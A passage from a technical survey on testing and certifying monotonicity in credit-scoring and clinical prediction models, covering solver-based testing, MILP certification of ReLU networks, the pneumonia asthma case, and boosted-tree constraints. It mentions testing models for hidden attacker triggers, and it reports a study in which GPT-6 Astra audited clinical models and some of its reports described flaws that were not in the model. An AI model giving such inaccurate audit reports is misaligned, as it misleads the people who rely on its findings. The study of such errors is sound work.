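| Training method (10 models each) | Property-based testing | Adaptive random testing | Verification-based testing |
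|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Random forest | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Support vector machine | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| AdaBoost | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Gradient boosting | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Neural network | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Naive Bayes | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| LightGBM with constraints | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All 90 models | 42 | 58 | 68 |

Each number is the count of models in which a method found at least one violation. Verification-based testing found violations in the most models, and it took less time than the other two methods on every model. Its advantage was clearest for LightGBM, where violations were rare. It found them in two models that the constraints should have made monotone, while random and property-based testing found none. This took 18 retrainings of the tree for one model and 35 for the other.

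It also missed nine models that the other methods caught. All nine were trained on ERA or ESL, two datasets on which every model predicted poorly, with accuracy below 0.62 even on the training data. Sharma and Wehrheim suggest that the decision trees generalised differently from the models they approximated. A stand-in can therefore direct the search to the wrong places, so it makes sense to run a random search as well.

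Together, the three methods found violations in 75 of the 80 models trained without constraints. Some of these violations may not be faults, because Sharma and Wehrheim chose the expected directions partly from their own assumptions. For the income dataset, they expected the predicted chance of earning at least $50,000 to rise with age, education, working hours and capital gains. The assumption about age is doubtful for people past retirement age. The solver can also return implausible applicants unless the tester writes conditions that exclude them.

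*MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a general tool. The user writes one condition on the inputs and another that the outputs must meet, and can choose a neural network instead of a tree as the stand-in. To test invariance to sex, for instance, the user assumes two people who differ only in sex and asserts that the model's predictions for them are equal. Sharma and colleagues ran the tool on 56 models from 24 datasets, looking for discrimination, for contradictions such as classifying something as a dog but not as an animal, and for hidden triggers that an attacker could use to force a chosen output. They did not test monotonicity, but it fits the same format. The user would assume that one feature is at least as high in the second input and the rest are equal, and assert that the second output is at least as high too.

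### An index from response curves

A tester may want to know how common violations are as well as whether they exist. Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Trees*, use an index based on response curves. For each of 100 people in the test data, they compute the curve at 100 sampled values of a feature and check whether it ever moves the wrong way. If A is the number of people whose curve contains at least one violation and B is the number whose curve contains none, the index is

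(B − A) ÷ (B + A)

The index runs from −1, when every curve contains a violation, to 1, when none does. When several features have an expected direction, the index is averaged over them. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 gives the share of curves without a violation, which is easier to interpret.

Yakushev and colleagues used the index to test whether a language model can follow an instruction about direction. In their system, a language model builds a decision tree in small steps, using tools to inspect data and edit branches. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, the list of expected directions and the formula for the index, and told it to maximise the index. For comparison, they trained ordinary decision trees with no such requirement, and LightGBM models under monotonicity constraints.

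| Dataset | Ordinary tree: index | Ordinary tree: share of clean curves | Tree built by GPT-5: index | Constrained LightGBM: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.83 | 92% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.45 | 73% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blog comments | 0.74 | 87% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Loan default | 0.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the loan data, half of the ordinary trees' curves moved in the wrong direction at some point. GPT-5's trees had almost no violations, and they predicted better than the ordinary trees on all four datasets. GPT-5 also engineered features and chose splits in ways the ordinary method could not, so the better predictions may not be due to monotonicity.

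Under the index, a curve counts as violating whether it dips by a thousandth of a percentage point or reverses completely. Flat curves count as clean, so a model that ignores the feature scores a perfect 1. A score of 1 is also based on a sample, and by the sampling formula, 100 clean curves for a feature are compatible with violations in the curves of up to about 3% of people. Yakushev and colleagues describe LightGBM's perfect score as guaranteed by its design, but Sharma and Wehrheim's two faulty models are a reason to be careful about that claim. An index based on 100 curves would probably not have revealed violations as rare as the ones in those models.

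Response curves drawn for one person can also miss a fault that affects that person. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data, which contain the criminal records of 6,172 people arrested in Florida. They penalized responses in the wrong direction during training. The predicted risk should rise with four of the 13 features, the counts of prior adult convictions and of three kinds of juvenile offence. For one defendant, all four response curves rose as they should, yet the network gave a higher risk to an otherwise identical defendant with lower counts.

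This can happen because a tester who plots only the original defendant's curves misses violations on other people's curves. If we raise the lower counts one at a time until they match the original defendant's, the risk falls overall, so it must fall in at least one step. That step lies on the response curve of someone with an intermediate record. To be sure that there are no violations, the tester has to check the curves of every possible defendant.

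### Turning monotonicity into an optimisation problem

Liu and colleagues found a way to do this for neural networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs it if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. A network with one layer of such units computes

f(x) = Σ aᵢ × ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and offset of unit i, and aᵢ is the weight on its output. The graph of this function consists of flat pieces joined at the points where a unit switches on or off. Let zᵢ be 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. The slope of the output in feature j is then

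slope in feature j = Σ aᵢ × wᵢⱼ × zᵢ

If this slope is never negative in the permitted range of inputs, the network is monotone in feature j, meaning that its output never falls as the feature rises. To check this, the tester needs to find only the smallest slope in that range. If that slope is negative, the tester learns where the violation is.

The difficulty is that not every combination of units can be on together. A solver has to consider only the combinations that some input actually produces. Liu and colleagues express this with two inequalities per unit:

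wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ uᵢ × zᵢ

wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≥ lᵢ × (1 − zᵢ)

Here uᵢ and lᵢ are the highest and lowest values the weighted sum can take over the input range. If zᵢ is 1, the lower inequality forces the sum to be at least zero, and if zᵢ is 0, the upper one forces it to be at most zero. The result is a mixed integer linear program, in which the quantity to minimise and all the conditions are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Engineers use such programs for scheduling and routing, and good commercial solvers exist.

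The missed-payments model from earlier can serve as an example. A network with three units reproduces its predictions of 4%, 9%, 7% and 15%, where x is the number of missed payments, from 0 to 3:

risk = 4 + 5 × ReLU(x) − 7 × ReLU(x − 1) + 10 × ReLU(x − 2)

The program minimises 5z₁ − 7z₂ + 10z₃. The middle unit is on only when x is at least 1, and then the first unit is on too, so the minimum is 5 − 7 = −2, rather than the −7 it would be if the middle unit could be on alone. This slope occurs between one and two missed payments, where the risk drops from 9% to 7%. If the middle weight were −4 instead of −7, no possible combination would give a negative slope, and the solver would certify the network.

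Liu and colleagues also give a version for a single person. It searches for the highest output among all inputs that are no higher than the person's on the features with an expected direction and identical on the rest. If that output exceeds the person's own, there is a violation. The search covers changes to several features at once, so it would catch the COMPAS case that the response curves missed.

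### How the cost grows

Each unit adds a variable that must be 0 or 1, so the number of combinations the solver must check in the worst case doubles with every unit. In practice, solvers avoid checking most of them. Liu and colleagues certified networks with 100 first-layer units, trained on the COMPAS data, in under four seconds on a machine with 48 processor cores. They consider an exact solution impractical at around 1,000 whole-number variables.

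The tester can sometimes stop before the solver finds the exact smallest slope. The solver keeps a lower limit on that slope and raises it as it works. If the limit reaches zero, the tester has a valid certificate that there are no violations. If time runs out while the limit is still negative, the result is inconclusive.

Networks with more layers are harder to certify because the slope depends on products of on-off variables from different layers. Liu and colleagues show that writing these products out requires a new variable for every path through the network. Three layers of 100 units would have a million paths. They therefore split a deep network into two-layer blocks and certify each block separately. Feeding the output of one monotone function into another gives a monotone function, so if every block passes, the whole network is monotone. A monotone network can still fail this test,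 because a wrong-way response in one block can cancel out in the next. To avoid rejecting good networks, they train each block to be monotone and increase the training penalty until the solver certifies it.

Checking the signs of the weights takes much less computation. If the product of the weights along every path from a feature to the output is positive, the network must be monotone in that feature. But this check would reject many monotone networks. In one network that Liu and colleagues certified as monotone, 42,972 of 100,000 paths had negative products.

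Credit scoring often uses ensembles of decision trees instead of neural networks. If the deployed model is a single tree, Sharma and Wehrheim's method needs no stand-in. The tree translates exactly into logical rules, so a "no solution" result from Z3 proves that there are no violations. An ensemble that adds up the outputs of many trees also translates exactly, but the solver must determine which combinations of branches one applicant can reach. One hundred trees with eight branches each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, although most contain branches that contradict each other. If every tree is monotone by itself, the sum must be too, so a tester can try checking the trees separately. As with blocks of a neural network, failing this check doesn't prove that the whole model has a violation. One tree may lower the risk by 1 point at the second missed payment while another raises it by 2, so the sum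 still rises.

Another option is to build a model that is easy to verify. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) note that exact verification still scales poorly with the number of neurons. They construct a network as the difference between two subnetworks, Φ₊ − Φ₋, and force all the weights in each to be non-negative, so neither subnetwork's output can fall when any input rises. If every input lies between a low value and a high value, the network's output lies between Φ₊(low) − Φ₋(high) and Φ₊(high) − Φ₋(low), so bounding it takes only two runs of the network, whatever its size.

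These bounds can be loose. For a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, one choice of subnetworks gives bounds of −2 and 2, and another gives −1 and 1. Fingerhut and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the bounds tight. On their deep networks, the bounds were 5.1% wider than those from a leading general-purpose method, which was orders of magnitude slower. Their networks predicted less accurately than ordinary networks in six of seven comparisons, by at most about 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

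The test problems were mathematical functions and physical systems such as a pendulum. The bounds limit the size of the output but don't establish its direction. The design could still give directional guarantees for a classifier. If a feature feeds only into Φ₊, raising it can never lower the output, and proving this requires no solver. Other features can still move the output either way.

### What a certificate covers

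A certificate of monotonicity proves that there are no violations, which sampling cannot do, but only for the features, input range and model used in the proof. For example, Liu and colleagues chose five of 28 features for predicting loan default, and a certificate for those five would not cover the other 23. They required the predicted risk to rise with past bankruptcies and the debt-to-income ratio, and to fall with credit score, length of employment and annual income.

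The input range is a box that sets a minimum and maximum for each feature and allows every combination of values within those limits. The guarantee does not cover an applicant whose income is above the maximum. Inside the box, the proof covers impossible applicants as well as possible ones, so it is stricter than necessary. For example, a network could fail only because of applicants with more overdue accounts in the past six months than in the past twelve. The tester can exclude these applicants by adding a rule to the program that the six-month count must not exceed the twelve-month count, but must first recognize that the rule is needed.

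The certificate also depends on which features the tester chose to hold fixed. If a network is certified for both income and the debt-to-income ratio, a raise with unchanged debts cannot raise the predicted risk, because income goes up and the ratio goes down. If the applicant also borrows enough to increase the ratio, the certificate permits any result, because the higher income can only lower the risk or leave it unchanged, while the higher ratio can only raise it or leave it unchanged. The certificate does not cover comparisons between features, such as Chen and Ye's requirement that a longer payment delay should count for more than a shorter one. A tester could check that with a similar program by minimising the difference between two slopes.

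A certificate for the score also applies to decisions, whatever cut-off the lender chooses. But like the response-curve index, it does not require the output to respond to the feature at all.

The proof applies to one set of weights, so the developer has to run the solver again after retraining the model. Anyone who only receives scores from a vendor does not have the weights, so they can search for violations but cannot prove that there are none.

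## Reading the risk curves of hospital models

A solver checks only the directions that a tester specifies. With an additive model, a clinician can instead look at how the model responds to each feature and notice patterns that nobody expected. The best-known example comes from models that predict deaths from pneumonia.

### Models that add up one curve per feature

An additive model has a separate curve for each feature. To score a patient, it reads one number off each curve and adds the numbers up:

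ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, and fⱼ is the curve for feature j. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so adding one point to the right side multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In other additive models, the training data determine each curve's shape, so it can rise, level off or fall.

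These plots also make monotonicity easy to check. In most models, a feature's response curve differs from person to person, which is why finding no violations in one defendant's curve proved little in the COMPAS example. In an additive model, everyone's response curve has the same shape on the log-odds scale, and the other features only shift it up or down. So if the plotted curve never moves against the expected direction, the model has no violations in that feature for anyone.

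*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses a version that also has terms for pairs of features, plotted as heat maps. Pair terms can improve accuracy, but they make a person's response curve for one feature depend on a second feature again. In the paper's pneumonia model, the term for age and cancer fell with age for patients with cancer and rose with age for everyone else. A tester who expects risk to rise with age has to add this term to the age curve before judging the model.

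### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor.

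The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The researchers knew ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing. If hospitals also treated pregnant women aggressively, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending those women home. They used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct that by changing one weight.

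Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on one of the project's datasets, which had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.9%) had died. The team also trained models to predict which patients of a large hospital would return within 30 days of discharge.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
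| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive models performed about as well as the forests and boosted trees, or better. The table has no neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, slightly more than the additive model with pair terms did. The readmission model had over 4,000 terms, too many to inspect carefully, so Caruana and colleagues examined only those that contributed most to individual patients' scores.

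The pneumonia model again gave asthmatic patients a lower risk. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. In his slides for a talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana adds a history of heart disease to the list. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimated the size of some of these effects in the same data. The odds of death were over 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. The asthma effect reduces a 10.9% risk of death to about 8.9%.

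The age curve was flat up to 50, rose slowly until 66 and then quickly until 90. It also had small upward jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and that the jump at 86 might reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently. They thought the drop was probably noise, because the data included very few people that old. A monotonicity check would flag only the drop, since both jumps go in the expected direction.

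The plots also showed gaps in the data. For 91% of patients, the recorded heart rate was 0, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A tester who raised the heart rate from 60 to 100 would therefore learn nothing about how the model treats real patients with normal heart rates, because those rates are recorded as 0.

### Why a correct pattern can be dangerous

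Suppose pneumonia kills 11% of patients without asthma. It would kill 25% of asthmatic patients if they stayed at home, but a hospital sends them all to intensive care, where 9% die. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts a 9% risk of death for asthmatic patients. If the hospital then starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, the asthmatic patients go home and 25% of them die. Testing on held-out records would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatic patients in those records also received intensive care.

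*The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes the output of such a model as the risk "under current care". The doctor instead needs to know the risk if the patient goes home. *From algorithms to action* (2022) makes the same point about cancer treatment, where a model that is accurate under past policy can harm patients when doctors use it to change that policy.

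Adding treatment to the model as a feature does not generally solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts cardiovascular disease within five years, built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it predicts a risk of 11%. Changing only the medication field to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%, but this does not mean she should stop taking it. Doctors probably prescribed the medication to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk but is not included in the model. Training only on people who take no medication would give roughly the same 8%, for the same reason.

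The expected direction therefore depends on what the model is for. In his slides, Caruana describes the unedited pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to make treatment decisions. An insurer forecasting deaths under usual care should want asthma to lower the predicted risk, because asthmatic patients will continue to get intensive care, whereas a doctor deciding whom to admit should want asthma to raise it. A counterfactual pair in which asthma lowers the predicted risk would therefore pass a test of the model for insurers but fail a test of it for doctors. A score for allocating donor livers has a similar paradox involving cancer.

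All this assumes that intensive care explains the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues (2015) state this as fact, but *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), which Caruana co-wrote, describes it as something researchers suspect. The explanation is plausible, but the curve alone cannot confirm it.

### Jumps and peaks near treatment thresholds

Treatment can also distort the curves of lab measurements. Doctors often begin or intensify treatment when a measurement crosses a round number. If the treatment works well but the threshold is too high, the death rate rises up to the threshold and falls beyond it, where treatment begins. The fall is sudden if doctors follow the threshold strictly and more gradual if they use it as a loose guide. Lengerich and colleagues, who first presented the work in *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds* (2022), reproduced such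 patterns in simulations.

They looked for these patterns in four datasets. The pneumonia data came from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and the other three were versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive care at a Boston hospital, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalisations. They built the additive models from decision trees, which can represent sudden jumps that smoother curves would blur. To estimate uncertainty, they refitted the models on 100 random resamples of the data.

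They then ran two tests on each curve:

- **Sudden jumps.** At each cut-point, the program replaces the nearby part of the curve with a straight line. It then calculates T = ln P(outcomes | original curve) − ln P(outcomes | straightened curve). A large positive T means that the recorded deaths fit the jump better than a smooth change.
- **Non-monotone stretches.** The program computes the slope at each cut-point, keeps only its sign, and uses a statistical method called changepoint detection to find where the sign changes. It reports peaks but not valleys, because a valley is often just the healthy range of a measurement, with danger on both sides.

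Neither test requires an expected direction. They find unusual shapes, and clinicians have to work out what caused them.

The main example is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. APACHE II, a widely used score for the severity of illness, assigns more risk as creatinine rises and has a threshold at 3.5 mg/dL. In the newest MIMIC data, the estimated risk of death peaked at about that level and fell sharply at much higher ones, a stronger reversal than in the previous version. Use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL. Lengerich and colleagues infer that dialysis protected the sickest patients, and that more patients with moderately raised creatinine might benefit from it.

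Sodium showed a similar reversal in all three versions. Risk rose above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L but began to fall at 150, where doctors gave more water and electrolytes. Patients above 155 had a lower estimated risk than patients at 145. Other distortions faded over the years. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother, for example, though one at 80 remained.

The curves match the recorded treatments, which supports this explanation but does not prove that earlier dialysis would save lives. Many people with very high creatinine have long-standing kidney failure and already receive regular dialysis, so they may differ from people with a recent moderate rise in ways the model does not capture. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing the cause would take prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time. They also warn that some jumps may come from sparse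 data.

### Auditing models without readable curves

The 1990s project rejected neural networks because nobody could see what they had learned. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could find out what a model had learned just by running it on inputs of its choice. Liu and Yang trained eight models, including neural networks and additive models, on data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. They then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy: a risk factor with its direction reversed, a group of patients whose predicted risk was too low, or an implausible step in a risk curve.

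GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without being told about any flaws, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). A script that Liu and Yang had written for these kinds of flaw found all 24. These results weaken the case against black-box models. However, there was little reason to prefer one here, since all eight original models had AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794.

The audits also produced many false alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real features of the models that were too small to count as problems, but 15% of all checkable reports described something that was not in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. There is therefore little reason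 to trust an explanation for a surprising bump, such as retirement for the jump at 67, until someone finds the bump again in new data.

### Editing a curve after training

Once clinicians decide a curve is wrong for its intended use, they can edit it. Wang and colleagues built a tool for this, GAM Changer, and used it with a physician on the pneumonia model. They set the asthma effect to zero and raised the curve for people over 100 to the level of slightly younger patients. They also smoothed the jump between ages 86 and 87, where the predicted probability of death rose by 4.89%, because it could cause patients just under 87 to miss care.

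The tool can also make a stretch of a curve monotone with isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never moves the wrong way. The missed-payments model from earlier shows how it works. Its predicted risks were 4%, 9%, 7% and 15%, so the second and third values are in the wrong order. Isotonic regression replaces both with their average, weighted by the 20 and 12 applicants in those groups:

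(20 × 9 + 12 × 7) ÷ 32 = 8.25

The repaired risks are 4%, 8.25%, 8.25% and 15%.

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether an edit is right. The change for people over 100 affected 28 of the 5,000 patients used for checking and added two errors, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. But if treatment has distorted the records, a correct repair should make the model fit them worse. Someone has to judge whether to make the edit, and experts may disagree. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a loan model in which the predicted chance of repayment rose as the debt-to-income ratio went from 0 to 3%. Five thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing, but two of them still removed the pattern. One of those two also worried that the tool would let anyone add whatever relationship they wanted.

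### Confounding that moves to other features

Developers can also impose a monotonicity constraint during training, though this may reduce accuracy. In *Monotone models*, a discussion on the website of the additive-model software InterpretML, Garve asked the software's developers for this option. Caruana replied that a model can use correlated features to get around a constraint. For example, if the data contain two copies of a feature and only one is constrained, the model can use the other to undo the constraint.

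Suppose hospital records list both asthma and inhaler prescriptions, and every patient with one has the other. Suppose also that an unconstrained model predicts 0.2 points less risk for these patients, 0.1 from each feature. Garve found such an equal split by copying a column in simulated data.

| Repair | Asthma term | Inhaler term | Total effect for an asthmatic patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
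| Forbid a negative asthma term in training | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Remove the asthma column before training | none | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Train freely, then set the asthma term to 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Train freely, then set both terms to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constraint makes the asthma curve look right but leaves every asthmatic patient's score unchanged. A test that changes only the asthma field would find no violation, but one that also recomputes the prescription to match would. Removing the asthma column also leaves the scores unchanged, so Caruana advises developers to keep suspect features in during training and edit them afterwards.

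Editing the asthma curve alone removes only half the effect in this example. When the correlation is weaker, the asthma term usually accounts for more of the effect, so editing it removes more. But the pneumonia model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease, and correcting the asthma curve doesn't fix that.

Garve preferred constraints in training, arguing that a later edit only changes the model's output, like replacing every negative prediction with zero. Other users in the discussion wanted constraints because regulators or business partners expected predictions to rise or fall with certain features. One needed the model to be monotonic in every feature, and Caruana agreed that constraints in training were the best method in that case. In the asthma example, constraining both terms would leave no term where the pattern could appear. But a hospital could rarely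 make every feature monotonic, because measurements such as temperature and blood pressure are dangerous at both extremes.

InterpretML now supports both methods, but its developers still generally recommend editing after training. The documentation for *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* warns that the automatic edit leaves pair terms unchanged, so anyone who needs the whole model to be monotone in a feature must exclude any pair terms that contain it.

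Editing lets the developer see the suspicious pattern before removing it, whereas a partial constraint can hide it. But neither method shows what an asthmatic patient's risk would be at home. Wang and colleagues' edit gives asthmatic patients an average risk, and they acknowledge that the true effect may be positive. If hospitals admitted nearly all such patients, the records contain little evidence of how they would have fared at home. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore recommend that developers first specify the treatment decision and then predict the outcome under each option. This requires either data from randomised trials or records in which some patients received each treatment, analysed with causal methods that account for why they received it.

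## Credit models built with and without direction constraints

Many features in a credit application have an accepted direction, whereas a hospital can rarely constrain every feature of a model. Late payments and debts should raise the predicted risk of default, and income should lower it. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) describes boosted trees with monotonicity constraints as an increasingly standard part of credit modelling, although older logistic scorecards still dominate much of regulated lending. Boosted trees are ensembles in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.

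### Reasons for a refusal

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to disclose their principal reasons for refusing a credit application. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, advises in its official interpretation that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, so ticking the closest item on a standard form is not enough. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

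The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the CFPB's example, the notice may give "length of residence" as the reason without adding that the period was too short. The applicant has to guess the direction, and if the model is not monotone, acting on the natural guess can raise their predicted risk. Suppose the missed-payments model from earlier counts currently overdue accounts. It predicts a 7% risk for an applicant with two overdue accounts and 9% for an applicant with one. A lender that refuses applicants whose predicted risk is above 6% turns down an applicant with two and gives overdue accounts as the reason. If the applicant pays one off and applies again, their predicted risk rises to 9%.

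A monotonicity constraint prevents this, but it does not guarantee that acting on a reason will help. The score may not change, because the constrained curve can be flat at that point. Real actions also tend to change several features at once. Suppose an applicant has two credit cards, each with a limit of 5,000, and owes 3,000 on one of them. The lender refuses the application and gives the number of cards as the reason. Closing the unused card reduces that number but also raises the share of available credit in use from 30% to 60%. A model that is monotone in both features may still predict a higher risk.

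### The rules in late 2026

The CFPB has withdrawn some of the guidance that researchers cite on this subject. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* list includes two circulars on refusal notices, both withdrawn on 12 May 2025. One of them, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The regulation itself is still in force, and the instruction about ticking the nearest reason still appears in a copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules and last checked that copy for updates on 24 August 2026.

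Banks also follow federal guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a faulty or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking agencies on 17 April, replaced a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, which had been the main document for fifteen years. It recommends that banks examine a model's "conceptual soundness", which covers its design, assumptions and choice of data. The guidance applies mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it covers boosted trees but not generative AI. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The OCC, which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models in its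 bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, writes that the 2011 guidance made monotonicity a governance requirement. Tan's other paper, published the same month, calls strict monotonicity a commitment that it adopts itself and "not a regulatory mandate". The second description fits the current rules better. A bank's validators can ask for a monotone score as evidence of sound design, but the guidance cannot require one, and Regulation B does not require lenders to disclose directions.

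The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but the resulting duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act because the technical standards were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Data protection law already requires firms to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated credit decisions, as Koklev (2025) notes in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*. Koklev regards such duties as an incentive to use interpretable models and does not mention any rule that prescribes the direction of a feature's effect.

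### How boosted trees enforce a direction

A decision tree grows by repeatedly splitting the training cases in two, and gives each final group (a leaf) a value that it adds to the risk score. XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used software libraries, enforce a constraint in two ways while the tree grows.

1. **Rejecting splits.** Suppose the program considers splitting applicants by whether they have missed two or more payments. It calculates the value each branch would have. If the branch with more missed payments would have the lower value, the program rejects the split.
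2. **Passing down bounds.** If the values are in the right order, say 4 points for fewer than two missed payments and 10 for two or more, the program takes a value between them, such as the midpoint of 7. No later leaf on the lower branch may exceed 7, and no later leaf on the upper branch may fall below it.

The bounds matter because later splits on other features can undo the order. Suppose the lower branch then splits by debt. Without bounds, its leaves would give 2 points to applicants with low debts and 12 to those with high debts. An applicant with high debts and one missed payment would score 12, but only 10 after missing another. With the bound, the high-debt leaf gives 7 points, so the score rises from 7 to 10 after the second missed payment.

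This method is stricter than necessary. If the upper branch also split by debt and gave 18 points to applicants with high debts, a value of 12 on the lower branch would keep the tree monotone, but the program would still reduce it to 7. Later trees can make up part of the shortfall, because the final score is the sum of all the trees, and a sum of monotone trees is monotone.

CatBoost, a third library, uses the same split at every node on a given level of the tree and adjusts the leaf values after each tree to keep the whole ensemble monotone. All three libraries can constrain only numeric features, because categories such as the purpose of a loan have no natural order. Sharma and Wehrheim found violations in two constrained LightGBM models, which is a good reason to test the finished model as well.

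Developers of neural networks can add a penalty to the training objective instead. Chen and Ye's earlier *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) does this for credit scoring with a network that learns a separate curve for each feature. The penalty is zero where a curve slopes the right way and grows with the square of the slope where the curve goes the wrong way. Training balances this penalty against the fit to the data, so small violations can remain. Tan warns that the remaining violations depend on the input and are hard to audit, so a developer who needs a guarantee also has to verify the trained network.

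### Recent and old missed payments

Lenders may also want pairwise monotonicity, under which one feature must count for at least as much as another. Chen and Ye define a weak and a strong version. Let b be the feature that should count for more, g the other feature, and f the predicted risk, with everything else unchanged. Both versions require that

f(b, g + c) ≤ f(b + c, g) for every c > 0

The strong version requires this for all values of b and g, and the weak version only where b and g are equal.

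Chen and Ye apply the strong version to severity, so a long payment delay must add at least as much risk as a short one, whatever else is on the borrower's record. They apply the weak version to time. If a borrower has as many missed payments from the past two years as from earlier years, another recent one must raise the predicted risk at least as much as another old one. They argue this is fair because a score that weighs old missed payments as heavily as new ones gives people little opportunity to improve.

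The strong version would be too demanding for comparing recent and old missed payments. Suppose the first, second and third recent missed payments add 10, 6 and 2 points to a risk score, and the first, second and third old ones add 5, 3 and 1. If a borrower has the same number of each, another recent missed payment always adds more than another old one. But if a borrower has two recent missed payments and no old ones, a third recent one adds only 2 points, while a first old one adds 5. This may be reasonable, since the old one shows that the borrower's difficulties are not new.

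The strong version also conflicts with additive models, in which one more short delay adds the same amount however many long delays there are. If the curve for long delays levels off, so that a sixth one adds nothing, the strong version requires that a short delay also add nothing, and the curve for short delays must then be flat everywhere. Curves that level off are common, so Chen and Ye put the two features into a joint term, which lets the effect of one depend on the other.

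Developers often keep an additive model if it predicts as well as a more complex one. Chen and Ye argue that this test is unsafe when the data lack certain combinations of feature values, as in their example of a borrower who could improve their score by waiting another month to pay. More data might never expose the fault, because borrowers who learned of it would avoid the combination that the model penalises.

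### Koklev's benchmark

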